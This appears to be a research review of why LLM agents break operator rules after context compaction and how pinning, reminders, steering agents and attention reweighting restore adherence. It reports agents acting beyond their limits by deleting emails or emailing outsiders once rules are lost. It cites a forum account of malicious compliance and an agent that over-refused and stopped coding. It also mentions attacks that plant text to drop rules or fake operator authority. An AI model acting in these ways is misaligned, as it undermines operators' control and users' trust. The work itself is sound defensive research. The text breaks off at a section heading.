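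Five of the nine tasks test organizational rules, which forbid otherwise normal actions, and the other four test safety norms that models often follow without being told to. The table shows how much the violation rate rose after the context was compacted, averaged over all models.

| Forbidden action | Type | Rise in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an email in a language other than English | organizational | 67 points |
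| Emailing someone outside the company | organizational | 62 |
| Sending a status report by email | organizational | 43 |
| Spending more than $100 | organizational | 43 |
| Deploying outside the approved region | organizational | 33 |
| Deleting data from a production database | safety norm | 14 |
| Reading a private access key | safety norm | 10 |
| Disclosing a customer's social security number | safety norm | 0 |
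| Disabling audit logs | safety norm | 0 |

Chen ran every task three times with seven models under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. No model broke the rule when it was fully visible. After compaction, the violation rate was 30% overall, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 and 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 59% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5. With pinning, no model broke the rule. A larger run with five of the models also found no violations when the rule was fully visible or pinned, and compaction raised the violation rate by 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43).

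When Chen left the rule out from the start, agents took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes. DeepSeek took it in 10 of 27 episodes (37%) without a rule and in 16 of 27 (59%) after compaction. Chen concludes that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, but 27 episodes per condition are too few to establish that.

The overall figure of 30% also depends on the choice of tasks. Violations rose by 50 points on average for the organizational rules and by 6 points for the safety norms. Chen attributes the gap to training, which has taught models to refuse some actions even when the context doesn't forbid them. A test that uses only well-known harms would therefore miss most of the increase. Operators usually write rules for matters that training does not cover, such as which region to deploy to.

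### Tracing the violations to the summary

If agents break rules because the summary deletes them, they should still obey whenever the rule survives. A language model checked whether the rule survived in 405 episodes, some of which included an attack on the summary. Agents never broke the rule in the 90 episodes where it survived, but broke it in 38% of the 315 where it did not. When a simple keyword search was used for the check instead, across all seven models, the violation rates were 1% and 43%.

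Chen also edited the summaries directly, because easy scenarios might produce both better summaries and better behavior. When GLM-5.1 received a summary without the rule, it violated the rule in 60% of episodes. Adding the rule to the same summary brought the rate back to 0%.

Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table gives violation rates on the five organizational rules, with 15 episodes per cell.

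| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good result in the main experiment evidently came from its summaries, since it did much worse with summaries from the other two models. The violation rate depends more on the summarizer than on the agent, but both matter. Averaged across agents, the rate ranges from 9% to 60% depending on the summarizer. Averaged across summarizers, it ranges from 29% to 55% depending on the agent. Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summarizer and not on the agent is therefore stronger than the table supports.

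The effect of compaction also depends on where the operator puts the rule. When the rule was in a system message, which the harness preserved, compaction caused no additional violations. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the same rule was a user instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry, and 33 when it was the output of a tool. An operator who controls the system prompt can therefore avoid deletion by putting the rule there. Users' instructions and policies loaded during a run need some other protection.

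Shorter summaries lost more rules. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of surviving rules fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. In a separate test, the violation rate reached 78% after four rounds of compaction. Compaction that kept only recent messages led to violations in 38% of episodes, while a method that always kept the oldest turn led to none. The second method would not protect a rule that a user adds halfway through an episode.

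A longer history can contribute to the deletion of rules, because more material has to fit into a summary of about the same size. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, inserted user constraints into histories of different lengths. In tool-use sessions of 10,000 tokens, about 90% of the constraints survived with the best summarizer. Survival fell as the histories grew to 100,000 tokens, while the summaries stayed about the same length. At the full length, only 17% survived on average across the methods and session types they tested.

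### How pinning works

Chen's harness copies each rule into a separate store that compaction cannot alter. After every compaction, it inserts the stored text into the new context, next to the summary. It then checks that the resulting context still implies the rule. The harness does not change the model or its tools.

The stored rule took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a history of 10,000 tokens or more. The harness adds one copy of the rule per compaction, so the number of added tokens does not depend on the number of turns. Adherence was 100% before compaction, 70% after it and 100% with pinning, so pinning recovered all of the lost adherence.

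Pinning did not make the agents refuse more permitted requests. Chen tested three models on seven kinds of such requests that resembled the forbidden ones, such as emailing a colleague or making a purchase below the limit. The models refused 1% of these requests with pinning and 10% when the rule was left in an uncompacted context, and they completed the rest. Each condition had 84 trials, so the difference is seven or eight requests. Each request was a single action, so the test did not measure whether pinning affects success on a long task.

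In the main experiment, pinning also kept violations at zero when Chen planted material in the history to make the summarizer drop the rule. Text that falsely claims the operator's authority can still sometimes override a pinned rule. Chen argues that preventing this requires a channel for operator instructions outside the text the model reads.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that restoring the rule is not always enough. They recreated Summer Yue's case with an agent that was based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and had to wait for approval before deleting emails. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, a message told it to continue but did not authorize any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. When the message also restated the constraint, it deleted emails in 13. Restating the constraint therefore recovered 17 of the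 30 percentage points of compliance lost after compaction, or 57%.

The summaries may explain the remaining violations. Wang and colleagues describe a session in which the summary dropped the constraint and also changed the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional emails and spam. A restored rule would then conflict with the summary's false account of what the user wanted. Some agents may also have taken the prompt to continue as permission. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries dropped the constraint, and still did so in 2 of the 25 whose summaries kept it. Pinning the user's original request along with the rule may therefore help.

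Chen's experiments test deletion and provide little evidence about dilution. In a test of length alone, GLM-5.1 still obeyed the rule in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens, but Gamage and Hadeliya and colleagues found large changes without compaction in much longer contexts. Pinning may reduce dilution for a while, because the restored rule is in a short context again. But Salle and colleagues note that many harnesses compact only when the context window is 90–95% full. With a million-token window, hundreds of thousands of tokens can accumulate between restorations, so the agent may also need the rule repeated between compactions.

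### Tests in existing agent frameworks

Chen repeated the test with widely available agent components, running 20 episodes in each setup. In LangGraph, a framework for building agents, adding a summarization step raised DeepSeek's violation rate from 0% to 65%. With the ready-made summarizer from LangMem, a related memory library, the rate was 95% for DeepSeek and 70% for GLM. GLM had no violations after compaction in Chen's main experiment, so an operator cannot assume that a model that follows the rules with one summarizer will follow them with another. A component in Microsoft's AutoGen that keeps only the most recent messages always removed the rule, and DeepSeek broke the rule in all 20 episodes.

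Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, examined only whether rules survived, by replaying recorded sessions through AutoGen and the coding-agent framework OpenHands. Rules in the system message survived in every case, however small the context limit. In OpenHands, rules in the ordinary history survived until the history reached the limit, and then the framework removed or weakened all of them. The system-message result agrees with Chen's finding and extends it to recordings of more realistic tasks.

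### Finding the rules to pin

Chen's method works only with rules that the harness can identify and quote. Real instructions mix rules with commands, background facts and preferences, and a rule that the harness doesn't recognize gets no protection.

*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) presents a program that uses a classifier to sort the lines of an agent's instructions into five types. The program keeps safety rules and working procedures unchanged, shortens facts and preferences, and reduces records of past events to placeholders. The researchers tested it on instruction files from public code repositories. When prompted to keep every safety rule word for word, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preserved 53% of the rules after one compaction to half the length and 10% after five. Some of this loss may be due to the researchers cutting overlong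 summaries to length before scoring them. Their program preserved 100% after one round and 96% after five.

Those last two figures count only the rules that the classifier had recognized. In a separate test of how many rules were missed, GPT-5.4-mini recognized every rule phrased as a command, but only 62% of those phrased as statements of fact. For example, "The patient is allergic to penicillin" rules out a whole class of prescriptions without stating a prohibition. Asking the model whether removing a line could make some action unsafe raised recognition of factual statements to 90%, but lowered recognition of the other phrasings by 4 to 10 points.

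They also tested whether better preservation led to better decisions. In 200 medical scenarios, an agent had to proceed with a treatment or refuse. The relevant safety information survived in 95.5% of cases with typed compaction, against 81% with Sonnet's summaries. The agent decided correctly in 97% of cases with typed compaction and 92.5% with Sonnet's summaries. Decisions improved only about a third as much as preservation, perhaps because the models already knew many of the dangers from training.

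Results on ordinary customer service tasks were mixed. In a simulated airline, agents with typed compaction completed 26.5% of tasks, compared with 34.2% for agents that had the full policy and 15.4% for agents whose policy had been cut short. The difference between typed compaction and the full policy was not statistically significant. In a simulated shop, agents with typed compaction completed more tasks than those with the full policy, 37.7% compared with 28.6%.

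Wang and colleagues look for rules earlier, during the conversation. A small language model reads each user message and copies any lasting constraint into a list. The usual summarizer handles the rest of the history, and the harness attaches the list to every summary. In three types of session, the list contained 90% to 95% of the inserted constraints, whereas the summaries alone had kept 1% to 12%. Reading the user messages in 100,000 tokens of history took at most 13 seconds.

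Adherence rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%, close to the level with a perfect copy of the rule. The test questions offered two answers, so an agent without the rule could score about 50% by guessing. The extractor reads only what the user writes, and would have missed the policy file in Gamage's experiment, which reached the agent through a tool. Because the extractor adds each constraint it finds to the list, the harness also needs a way to remove those the user later withdraws. Otherwise pinning would make the agent return to outdated rules, as Zhu and Yuan found with repetition.

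Better summarizers could reduce the need for a separate list. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, jointly trained models to carry out tasks and write summaries, but they report gains in coding success, not in how well the summaries preserve rules.

### SafeContext

Santos-Grueiro developed a remedy similar to pinning independently of Chen and published it in May 2026. It aims for what Santos-Grueiro calls policy-carriage integrity, which means that a rule that applies to the next action must reach the model, forbid and allow the same actions as before, and still refer to the same people, objects and conditions. A summary can keep a rule in some form and still fail this standard. Changing "never delete data" to "be careful with data" widens what the agent may do. If the summary preserves "do not delete this repository" but the agent has since moved to another one, the rule now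 protects the wrong repository.

SafeContext first classifies each piece of the history as a rule or ordinary data. It then reserves part of the context for the rules and lets the harness truncate or summarize the rest. One version reuses the reserved text from turn to turn. Another adds short reminders near the final request when the context is crowded. A separate check looks for rules that have become attached to the wrong object.

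Santos-Grueiro's results were much weaker than Chen's. Santos-Grueiro tested three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and limited the context to 260 tokens so that rules and data had to compete for space. With simpler compaction methods, the models followed every applicable rule in about 2.7% of cases. Pinning with reminders raised this to 6.1%, and reusing the pinned text raised it to 6.7%. When the harness already wrote careful, structured summaries, pinning with reminders did not change this rate, but it raised the average share of rules followed by about six percentage points.

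Much of the difference may come from the models rather than the remedy. Chen's agents always obeyed a rule they could see, so restoring it solved the problem. In a side test by Santos-Grueiro, Llama followed 36–50% of the rules when they came early in the context and 64–97% when they came last. These models can evidently ignore a visible rule even in a very short context, and pinning cannot correct that. The 260-token limit also makes the figures a poor guide to current agents, which have much longer contexts.

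A revised version of the paper replaces SafeContext with ControlCapsule, which keeps the rules in a registry outside the conversation and checks each proposed action against them. The revision also reports 90 trials in which no model proposed an unsafe action, although compaction had removed or damaged the rule in 20. The tool descriptions still contained hints about the policy, which may have been enough to prevent unsafe proposals. Chen's scenarios, by contrast, all end with a request that invites the violation, so the 30% rate applies to agents that receive such a request. If these requests are rare in everyday use, agents will break lost rules less often there.

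### When the rules exceed their reserved space

If the applicable rules don't fit in the space reserved for them, the harness has to leave some out, shorten them or stop. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 48 combinations of rules and space limits. Ordinary pinning inserted as many of the applicable rules as would fit and called the model even if some were missing. In 25 of the 48 cases, the agent would have continued with an incomplete set of rules, and nothing would have alerted the operator. Extra space reduced this to 20 cases.

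The remedy was to check, before calling the model, whether the complete set of rules fits. With this check, the harness stopped in the same 25 cases and never continued with an incomplete set. After stopping, it could split the task, request more space, hand the decision to a person or block actions that affect the outside world. ControlCapsule was equally safe but stopped in 27 cases, because its formatting took up more space than the bare rules. Santos-Grueiro therefore claims no advantage for it over simple pinning with the check.

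An agent that stops halfway through a job has also failed, so it matters how often the check triggers. When the harness tried to insert every rule instead of only the applicable ones, it had to stop in all 48 cases, although the applicable rules would have fitted in 23 of them. Selecting rules saves space but adds the risk that the harness omits a rule because it wrongly classifies it as inapplicable.

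Zerhoudi and colleagues found the same danger in instruction files where rules and procedures made up more than 40% of the text. Their program flagged 28% of these files as unsafe to compact to half their length. Without the final check, compacting these files appeared to preserve every rule but dropped an average of 57% of them. Such files made up only 1.4% of the sample.

A complete set of rules can also be too long for the model to follow even when it fits. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models with up to 12 constraints on a single answer. Average adherence to each constraint closely followed a simple formula, where k is the number of constraints:

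adherence = 72% × 0.922^(k − 1)

The formula gives 72% with one constraint and 35% with ten. Each additional constraint reduced remaining adherence by about 2% for Claude 4.7 and about 28% for DeepSeek.

Chen found no such loss when the harness pinned the relevant rule among 15 others, and the violation rate stayed at 0%. The other rules were irrelevant to the task, whereas every constraint in the 15-model study applied to the same answer. Pinning a long list of rules may therefore do little harm if few of them apply to any one action. An agent that must follow ten rules in a single email could still break several of them, even if all ten are pinned.

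## Reminders inserted during the run by the harness or a second model

A system reminder is a short message that the harness or a second model adds in response to an event in the run. By contrast, repetition at fixed intervals sends the agent the same text whether or not the rule is about to matter, and a pinned rule is reinserted only after compaction. In simple products, a programmed condition triggers a fixed sentence, while in recent research a second language model reads the run as it happens and writes the reminder itself.

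A message that a second model writes for the situation can also tell the agent that its current work breaks a rule. Kruthof's models failed to notice this even when they could state the rule. But the second model can be wrong, and the agent may then act on its mistake.

### A memory agent that can stay silent

*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses "behavioral state decay", in which information that should shape the agent's next action stops doing so, even if it is still in the context. This covers dilution of rules as well as forgotten facts, failed commands that the agent tries again, and unfinished subtasks.

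The remedy uses two language models, an action agent and a memory agent. The action agent does the task with its instructions and tools unchanged. The memory agent reads the task description, the last eight messages and a memory bank that it maintains. The bank has three parts. Knowledge entries hold stable facts, such as requirements and file paths. Procedural entries record what the action agent has tried and how it turned out. A status field holds the memory agent's notes on progress and risks, which the action agent never sees.

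Each time the memory agent runs, it first updates the bank with four tools, which change the status, save a knowledge entry, save a procedural entry or delete an entry. It then reads the updated bank and either writes a reminder or chooses not to intervene. Its instructions encourage a reminder only when a remembered item is likely to affect the next decision, and discourage general advice. The harness adds the reminder only to the action agent's next call, so old reminders do not pile up.

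In one test conversation, an airline customer claimed to have Gold status, but the airline's records listed a regular member. Without the memory agent, the action agent accepted the claim and paid compensation. When the memory agent was present, it reminded the action agent to rely on verified records. In another conversation, a reminder stopped the action agent from changing a basic-economy ticket, which the airline's policy forbids. Wu and colleagues report that successful reminders often came just before a tool call that would have changed something.

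The memory agent runs at the first step and then at a fixed interval, which was every step in the main experiments. Wu and colleagues mention other triggers, such as failed tests or repeated commands, but kept the schedule fixed to isolate the effect of the reminders. A longer interval would save money, but the memory agent receives only eight recent messages. If it ran every 20 steps, it would miss most of the conversation, including any rule a user stated in the missed part.

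### Task results, and the value of silence

Wu and colleagues used two benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks that automatic tests check at the end. In τ²-Bench, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company under each company's policies. Claude Opus 4.6 was the memory agent throughout.

| Benchmark | Action agent | Tasks | Success without memory agent | Success with it |
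|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 85 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| τ²-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 278 | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| τ²-Bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 278 | 66.2% | 68.7% |

Sonnet gained more, but it also had help from a stronger model. Opus received reminders from another copy of itself, so its results are a better test of the method. It gained two tasks out of 85 and seven out of 278, with one attempt per task, which could easily be chance.

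The researchers then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The table gives Sonnet's success rates on τ²-Bench. The full system solved two fewer shop tasks here than in the main comparison, so its overall rate is slightly lower.

| Help given to Sonnet | Airline (50 tasks) | Shop (114) | Telecom (114) | All 278 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 49.1% | 55.3% | 55.0% |
| Memory agent that may stay silent | 78.0% | 57.0% | 57.9% | 61.2% |
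| Memory agent that must send a reminder at every step | 72.0% | 58.8% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| Whole memory bank shown at every step | 74.0% | 52.6% | 57.9% | 58.6% |
| Reminders written without a memory bank | 62.0% | 54.4% | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| Mem0, a general memory product that retrieves stored facts | 68.0% | 59.6% | 58.8% | 60.8% |

Over all 278 tasks, the agent solved 170 with selective reminders and 171 with constant ones, a difference Wu and colleagues attribute to chance. The paper's abstract presents selective reminders as better, but they come out ahead only if the three companies are weighted equally, and that lead depends on three airline conversations. The option to stay silent may save tokens and distract the agent less, but this experiment does not show that it improves results.

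It also does not measure adherence to safety rules, because τ²-Bench's success rate combines failures caused by breaking a company's policy with those caused by a wrong lookup or an unfinished request. The results do not compare the same rule early and late in a run, so the recovered share cannot be calculated. The two airline conversations show how a reminder can prevent a violation, but they do not measure how often this happens.

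Some reminders did harm because the memory agent presented a guess with too much confidence, repeated what the action agent already knew, or raised a needless concern that led to extra checks. In work governed by safety rules, needless concerns could delay or block actions that the rules allow. Wu and colleagues describe these errors but do not count them.

### Training a smaller model to write the reminders

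Calling a model like Opus at every step is expensive, so Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-27B, a model with public weights, to act as the memory agent. They left the larger action agent, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, unchanged. Before training, adding the smaller model slightly lowered the action agent's average reward on a set of terminal tasks, from 0.709 to 0.693.

The small model first learned to imitate records of a prompted memory agent, including how that agent edited the bank and when it stayed silent. This raised the action agent's reward to 0.720. Reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that lead to better results, then raised it to 0.734. Because one pass-or-fail result gives little information about dozens of reminders, the researchers concentrated reinforcement learning on turns that earlier runs had marked as likely to decide the outcome.

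The trained memory agent raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench, which was held out of training, from 37.6% to 41.1%, a gain of three tasks out of 85. The gain is encouraging but too small to establish that the skill transfers.

### A steering agent for search tasks

Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning more heavily in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*. They target goal drift, which they define as a temporary subgoal taking over from the overall task. In their example, a search agent has already found the actress it needs to answer a question but runs three more searches on the same film. A steering agent watches the run and can send a short note, which the search agent sees only for its next action.

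The steering agent makes two separate decisions. On what Shen and colleagues call the fast path, it reads the history and answers yes or no to whether the next action will strongly influence the outcome. The harness does not wait for a written answer but reads the probabilities the model assigns to the two words. If v is the probability of "yes" relative to "no", and τ is a threshold the operator sets, the chance p of writing a note follows from:

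p / (1 − p) = [v / (1 − v)] / [τ / (1 − τ)]

With v = 0.8 and τ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 4/9, so the steering agent intervenes with probability 4/13, or 31%. Lowering τ to 0.5 raises this to 80%. An operator can therefore change how often the agent intervenes without retraining it.

When the fast path triggers an intervention, the same model reasons at length and writes the note. This slow path took about 30 seconds per call in the researchers' tests, compared with 0.3 seconds for the fast path. Checking every step is therefore practical as long as notes are rare.

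To train both paths, Shen and colleagues picked moments from earlier runs and had the steering agent write four different notes for each. They let the search agent continue twice after each note and twice without one, then compared the scores. The slow path learned to prefer notes that led to better scores than the group's average, which included the runs without a note. The fast path learned to rank moments by how much the notes changed the score in either direction. A moment where notes usually lower the score therefore ranks as high as one where they raise it by the same amount, so the system depends on the slow path to write a helpful note.

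### What steering gained and where it failed

The search agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and the steering agent was the newer Qwen3-8B. Shen and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct answer. Across seven sets of questions, the search agent averaged 42.7 on its own. An untrained steering agent raised this by 1.8 points and a trained one by 6.7, with slightly less than one note per task. Correcting the agent during the run worked better than having the second model write a plan in advance or check the answer at the end, which gave gains of about three and two points with the same training.

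The trained steering agent also helped search agents it had not trained with, adding 15.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 12.0 for Mistral 7B and 5.9 for Phi-4. On harder questions that required searching the open web, accuracy rose from 26.5% to 36.3% on one benchmark and from 16.8% to 23.8% on another. On a third, average accuracy stayed at 49.5%.

Steering worked less well in a team of five agents that divided the search. The steering agent could attach a note to work passed from one agent to the next, or send the work back for revision. When the untrained steering agent had to intervene at every handover, the average score fell from 42.5 to 35.3 and the number of turns rose from 9.2 to 24.1. Intervening less often reduced the loss to one point. Training the steering agent turned the loss into a gain of 5.3 points, but scores still fell by about three points on two of the three sets of simple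 questions, perhaps because the agents needed little correction on those.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from correcting drift. The steering agent's instructions require it to name the exact search query to run, so some of the improvement may come from having a stronger model choose the searches. When the trained steering agent intervened as often as possible, the gain for a single search agent grew to 17.1 points, which fits that explanation. Testing the trained steering model alone on the questions would help separate the two effects.

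The experiments included no safety rules, and adding them would be a problem under both research groups' training methods because the reward measures only whether the agent completes the task. A rule such as waiting for approval before deleting files can make a task slower or impossible to finish. A second model trained this way is not rewarded for recalling such a rule, and could learn to omit it or even to steer the agent past it. Training for safety would need a reward that also counts violations and needless refusals.

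### Reminders in deployed products

Developers already use simpler versions of these reminders. The software company Pydantic offers a reminder feature for agents, and its *system reminders* gives the example "Stay focused on the original request." sent at an interval of five. A reminder can also come from a function that uses the current state of the run to determine whether to send one. Pydantic says the feature is meant to counter "instruction fade", in which a model progressively ignores its initial guidance after many tool calls. Vectara, which sells a platform for building agents, recommends keeping reminders to around 30 tokens and moving anything near 300 into the system prompt.

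Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* gives the most detailed guidance. Developers who build on Claude can insert a message with the operator's authority later in the conversation. Suggested uses include new rules, a shrinking token budget, files that have changed on disk, and a user switching automatic approval on or off. If instructions conflict, the later system message takes precedence over earlier ones and over the original system prompt.

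A beta feature lets the developer mark a reminder as valid for one turn. Once another user message or tool result arrives, the model no longer receives the old reminder, and the developer no longer pays for its tokens. Wu et al. and Shen et al. chose the same one-call design.

Anthropic's guidance describes two ways a reminder can fail. Claude's training makes it resist instructions that seem to work against the user, even in system messages, so Anthropic advises developers to state what has changed rather than tell the model to ignore the user. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 can also mistake a system message that directly follows a tool result for an attack and ignore it, because they are trained to distrust instructions that arrive through tools. A harness would normally put a safety reminder there, since an agent in the middle of a long task receives little except tool results.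 For these two models, Anthropic recommends moving the user's own words into the user message, but it still recommends a system message for reminders from the harness.

Reminders can also cause over-refusal. In a Hacker News post titled *Regression*, a developer reports that Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, added an instruction to look for malware each time the agent read a file. According to the post, the agent used time and tokens on the analysis and found that the code was harmless, but then took the instruction to mean that it must not write or extend any code, and stopped working.

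Users of Anthropic's chat app have complained that a long conversation reminder makes Claude suspicious of them. *The Long Conversation Problem*, by feelthebern, describes productive conversations in which Claude became critical and distant once the reminder appeared in its visible reasoning. One user quoted there said that long conversations kept turning into discussions of the reminders. UX Magazine's version of the essay adds that users saw instructions for Claude to monitor them for symptoms of mental illness and began to doubt their own perceptions.

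These accounts are plausible but do not establish that the reminder caused the change. Codependent AI's *the truth about long conversation reminders* quotes a separate instruction to stay alert for mental health problems as a conversation develops, and describes that instruction as always active. Claude might therefore have become more watchful in a long conversation even without the reminder. People who noticed nothing unusual also had little reason to write about it.

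A model may acknowledge a reminder without letting the rule influence its work. In the forum post *Claude’s malicious compliance and normalization of deviance*, a user describes making Claude reread a file of rules at every prompt and confirm that it had done so. Claude later satisfied the wording of this instruction while defeating its purpose, and the user did not notice at the time. This is one person's experience, but it is a reason to test the agent's actions rather than rely on its confirmations.

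No one has published measurements of how much the reminders in Claude's products improve adherence, or how often they lead to refusals or misplaced suspicion. A useful test would compare responses to harmful and harmless requests in long sessions with the reminders, without them, and with a placebo like the one in *ContextEcho*.

### Following a wrong reminder

An agent that pays more attention to reminders will also pay more attention to wrong ones. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) measured this with web-browsing agents. They placed a short piece of advice in the agent's context at every step. The advice was correct in one condition, plausible but wrong for the task in another, and about a different task on the same website in a third. The table shows success rates on 231 tasks, which typically took 15 steps.

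| Model | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice | Advice for another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11% | 36% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23% | 53% | 1% | 24% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12% | 42% | 1% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33% | 62% | 7% | 31% |

The last column shows that extra text alone made little difference, and that the content determined whether the advice helped or harmed. Chen and colleagues conclude that wrong advice harms stronger agents more, based on the larger drop in their success rates in percentage points. But an agent that succeeds in only 11% of tasks cannot lose more than 11 points. With wrong advice, all four models lost between 79% and 94% of the successes they had without advice, and the strongest model lost the smallest share.

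On a separate set of tasks from the WebArena benchmark, agents followed the wrong advice with their first action in 63% to 72% of cases. When wrong advice had led the two Qwen models off the path they would otherwise have taken, they returned to it in only 7% to 15% of cases. For Qwen3.5-27B, wrong advice at every step also did significantly more damage than the same advice given once at the start. A harness that keeps sending an incorrect reminder can therefore do more harm with each repetition.

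Some tasks tested whether the agent would act on a correction. The website displayed an explicit notice that the agent was on the wrong track, while the advice told the agent to ignore the notice. Without advice, Qwen3.5-27B completed 25% of these tasks and Gemini 3 Flash completed 23%. With the wrong advice, neither model completed any.

Chen and colleagues moved the advice from the system prompt to a less prominent place, the end of each web page's description, but the damage stayed within half a point of its earlier level for all three models they tested. A general warning to verify the advice before acting reduced the damage, by 17 points for Qwen3.5-27B, but it also reduced the benefit of correct advice by 11 points. The warning made the agent less likely to follow advice, whether correct or not, so applying it to safety reminders could weaken valid rules along with false ones.

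On the WebArena tasks, Qwen3.5-27B did better when it received correct advice only after a failed first attempt (51% success) than when it had the advice from the start (42%). This approach is of little use for safety rules, because a second attempt cannot undo a deleted mailbox or a leaked password.

Wrong reminders can also come from an attacker. Anthropic warns developers not to copy tool output or web text into a system message, since the model would treat that text as an instruction from the operator. A second model that writes reminders makes this advice harder to follow, because it reads the same web pages and tool results as the agent. If it stores a false claim from a web page as a fact, it may later send that claim to the agent as a reminder. A safer harness would let the second model quote rules only from a list that outsiders cannot change.

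### Rules that were once correct

A reminder can also be wrong because the world has changed since the rule was written. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with a simulated company. An agent inherited six one-line notes from earlier work. One note prohibited reusing a targeted discount that had reportedly hurt customer retention. A newer record had withdrawn the prohibition, but nobody had updated the note. The agent could look up the sources behind two of the six notes, and a lookup would have revealed the newer record. Then a competitor cut its prices, which made the discount tempting, and the agent had to choose one of five actions.

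Six models followed the withdrawn prohibition in 77% of 150 trials. The rate was 75% in a repetition with new wording, 75% in a second scenario about choosing a supplier, and 63% for ten other models. Zhu and Yuan's models returned to outdated rules about as often, but the newer rule was still in their conversation, whereas Nakayashiki's agents had to look for it.

The agents checked the note with the prohibition in about 20% of trials, compared with 67% when Nakayashiki replaced the prohibition with neutral text. A firmly worded rule seems to discourage checking, possibly because it reads as settled. But in the main run, every agent that looked up the newer record on its own acted on it. When Nakayashiki used one of the two lookups to show the agents that record, the share of decisions in line with it rose from 23% to 97%. When the record confirmed the prohibition, showing it changed almost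 nothing, so checking did not lead agents to abandon valid rules.

Adding the date of the latest source record to each note did not help. Three of the six notes had newer sources, and a date does not show whether the change matters. Another test added a one-sentence instruction to prefer checking notes that state a limit or prohibition on an action the agent was considering. Decisions in line with the newer record rose from 16 to 150 out of 150. A similar instruction to check the oldest notes had no effect. Unlike the general warning in *The Compliance Trap*, the instruction about limits and prohibitions directs the agent to a specific check without making it distrust everything.

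The perfect score depended on a favorable setup. Only three of the six notes contained prohibitions, the agent could check two of them, and the outdated one concerned the most tempting action. With a single lookup, agents given the instruction checked the right note in 44% of trials, compared with the 33% expected from choosing randomly among the three. An agent with dozens of rules and few lookups would probably miss more outdated ones. More lookups also helped agents that didn't get the instruction. With four, they checked the critical note 89% of the time.

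Nakayashiki tested an expired prohibition, which made the agents too cautious. An outdated permission would be more dangerous. Anthropic describes how a harness can give the model standing consent for an expensive operation, refresh that consent every several turns, and send a notice when the user turns it off. A harness that kept refreshing the consent after the user withdrew it would repeatedly permit something the user had forbidden. Some products make such errors easy. Vectara says its reminders read the session's stored details only once, at the start, so they don't reflect later changes.

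Wu and colleagues' memory agent can delete outdated entries, but only after it detects that something has changed. A harness doesn't need to detect changes if it looks up the current rule in its own records before each reminder, as long as whoever changes a rule also updates the record.

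## Split-softmax and why attention to the system prompt shrinks

Attention reweighting changes the model's attention weights during generation so that chosen tokens count for more. It doesn't change the text in the context, whereas repetition, pinning and reminders all put text there. Only someone who runs the model can do this, because customers of an online service normally can't access the model's internal computation.

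Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach as a remedy for drift in long conversations in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, and called their rule split-softmax. PASTA, SpotLight and InstABoost use other rules to raise attention to chosen text. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, gave a mathematical reason why attention to a prompt shrinks, and tested an attention boost that grows with the length of the text.

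### Attention drops from one reply to the next

Li and colleagues gave two copies of a chatbot their own system prompts, such as "Always reply in French," and had them talk to each other, with one playing the user. For each round, they then replaced the simulated user's message with a test question and scored the answer from 0 to 1 with a short program, such as a language detector. In 200 conversations with LLaMA2-chat-70B, adherence to the system prompt fell markedly within eight rounds, and the chatbot increasingly followed the other copy's prompt. GPT-3.5's adherence fell less, by 10%.

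To look for a cause, the researchers measured π, the system prompt's share of attention. Each layer of a model has several attention heads, each with its own attention weights. For a given head, π is the sum of the weights on the system prompt's tokens, so a π of 0.04 means the system prompt receives 4% of that head's attention.

In 12 conversations with the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the share of one head's attention that went to the system prompt (π) stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply before the next reply. If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, π would have declined smoothly with every new token, whoever wrote it. Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation, in which the model's own tokens have internal representations similar to the system prompt's, while the user's tokens add new directions that draw attention away.

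The proof uses a simplified model without some of the usual layers. It guarantees that random user tokens make every direction in the model's space reachable once there are about four times as many tokens as dimensions. LLaMA2-70B has 8,192 dimensions, so this would take more than 32,000 tokens, eight times its context window. The proof illustrates a possible mechanism but does not predict the size of the measured drops.

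Attention and adherence fell together, but as Li and colleagues acknowledge, this does not establish that one caused the other. Raising π directly is a way to test for causation and a possible remedy.

### The split-softmax rule

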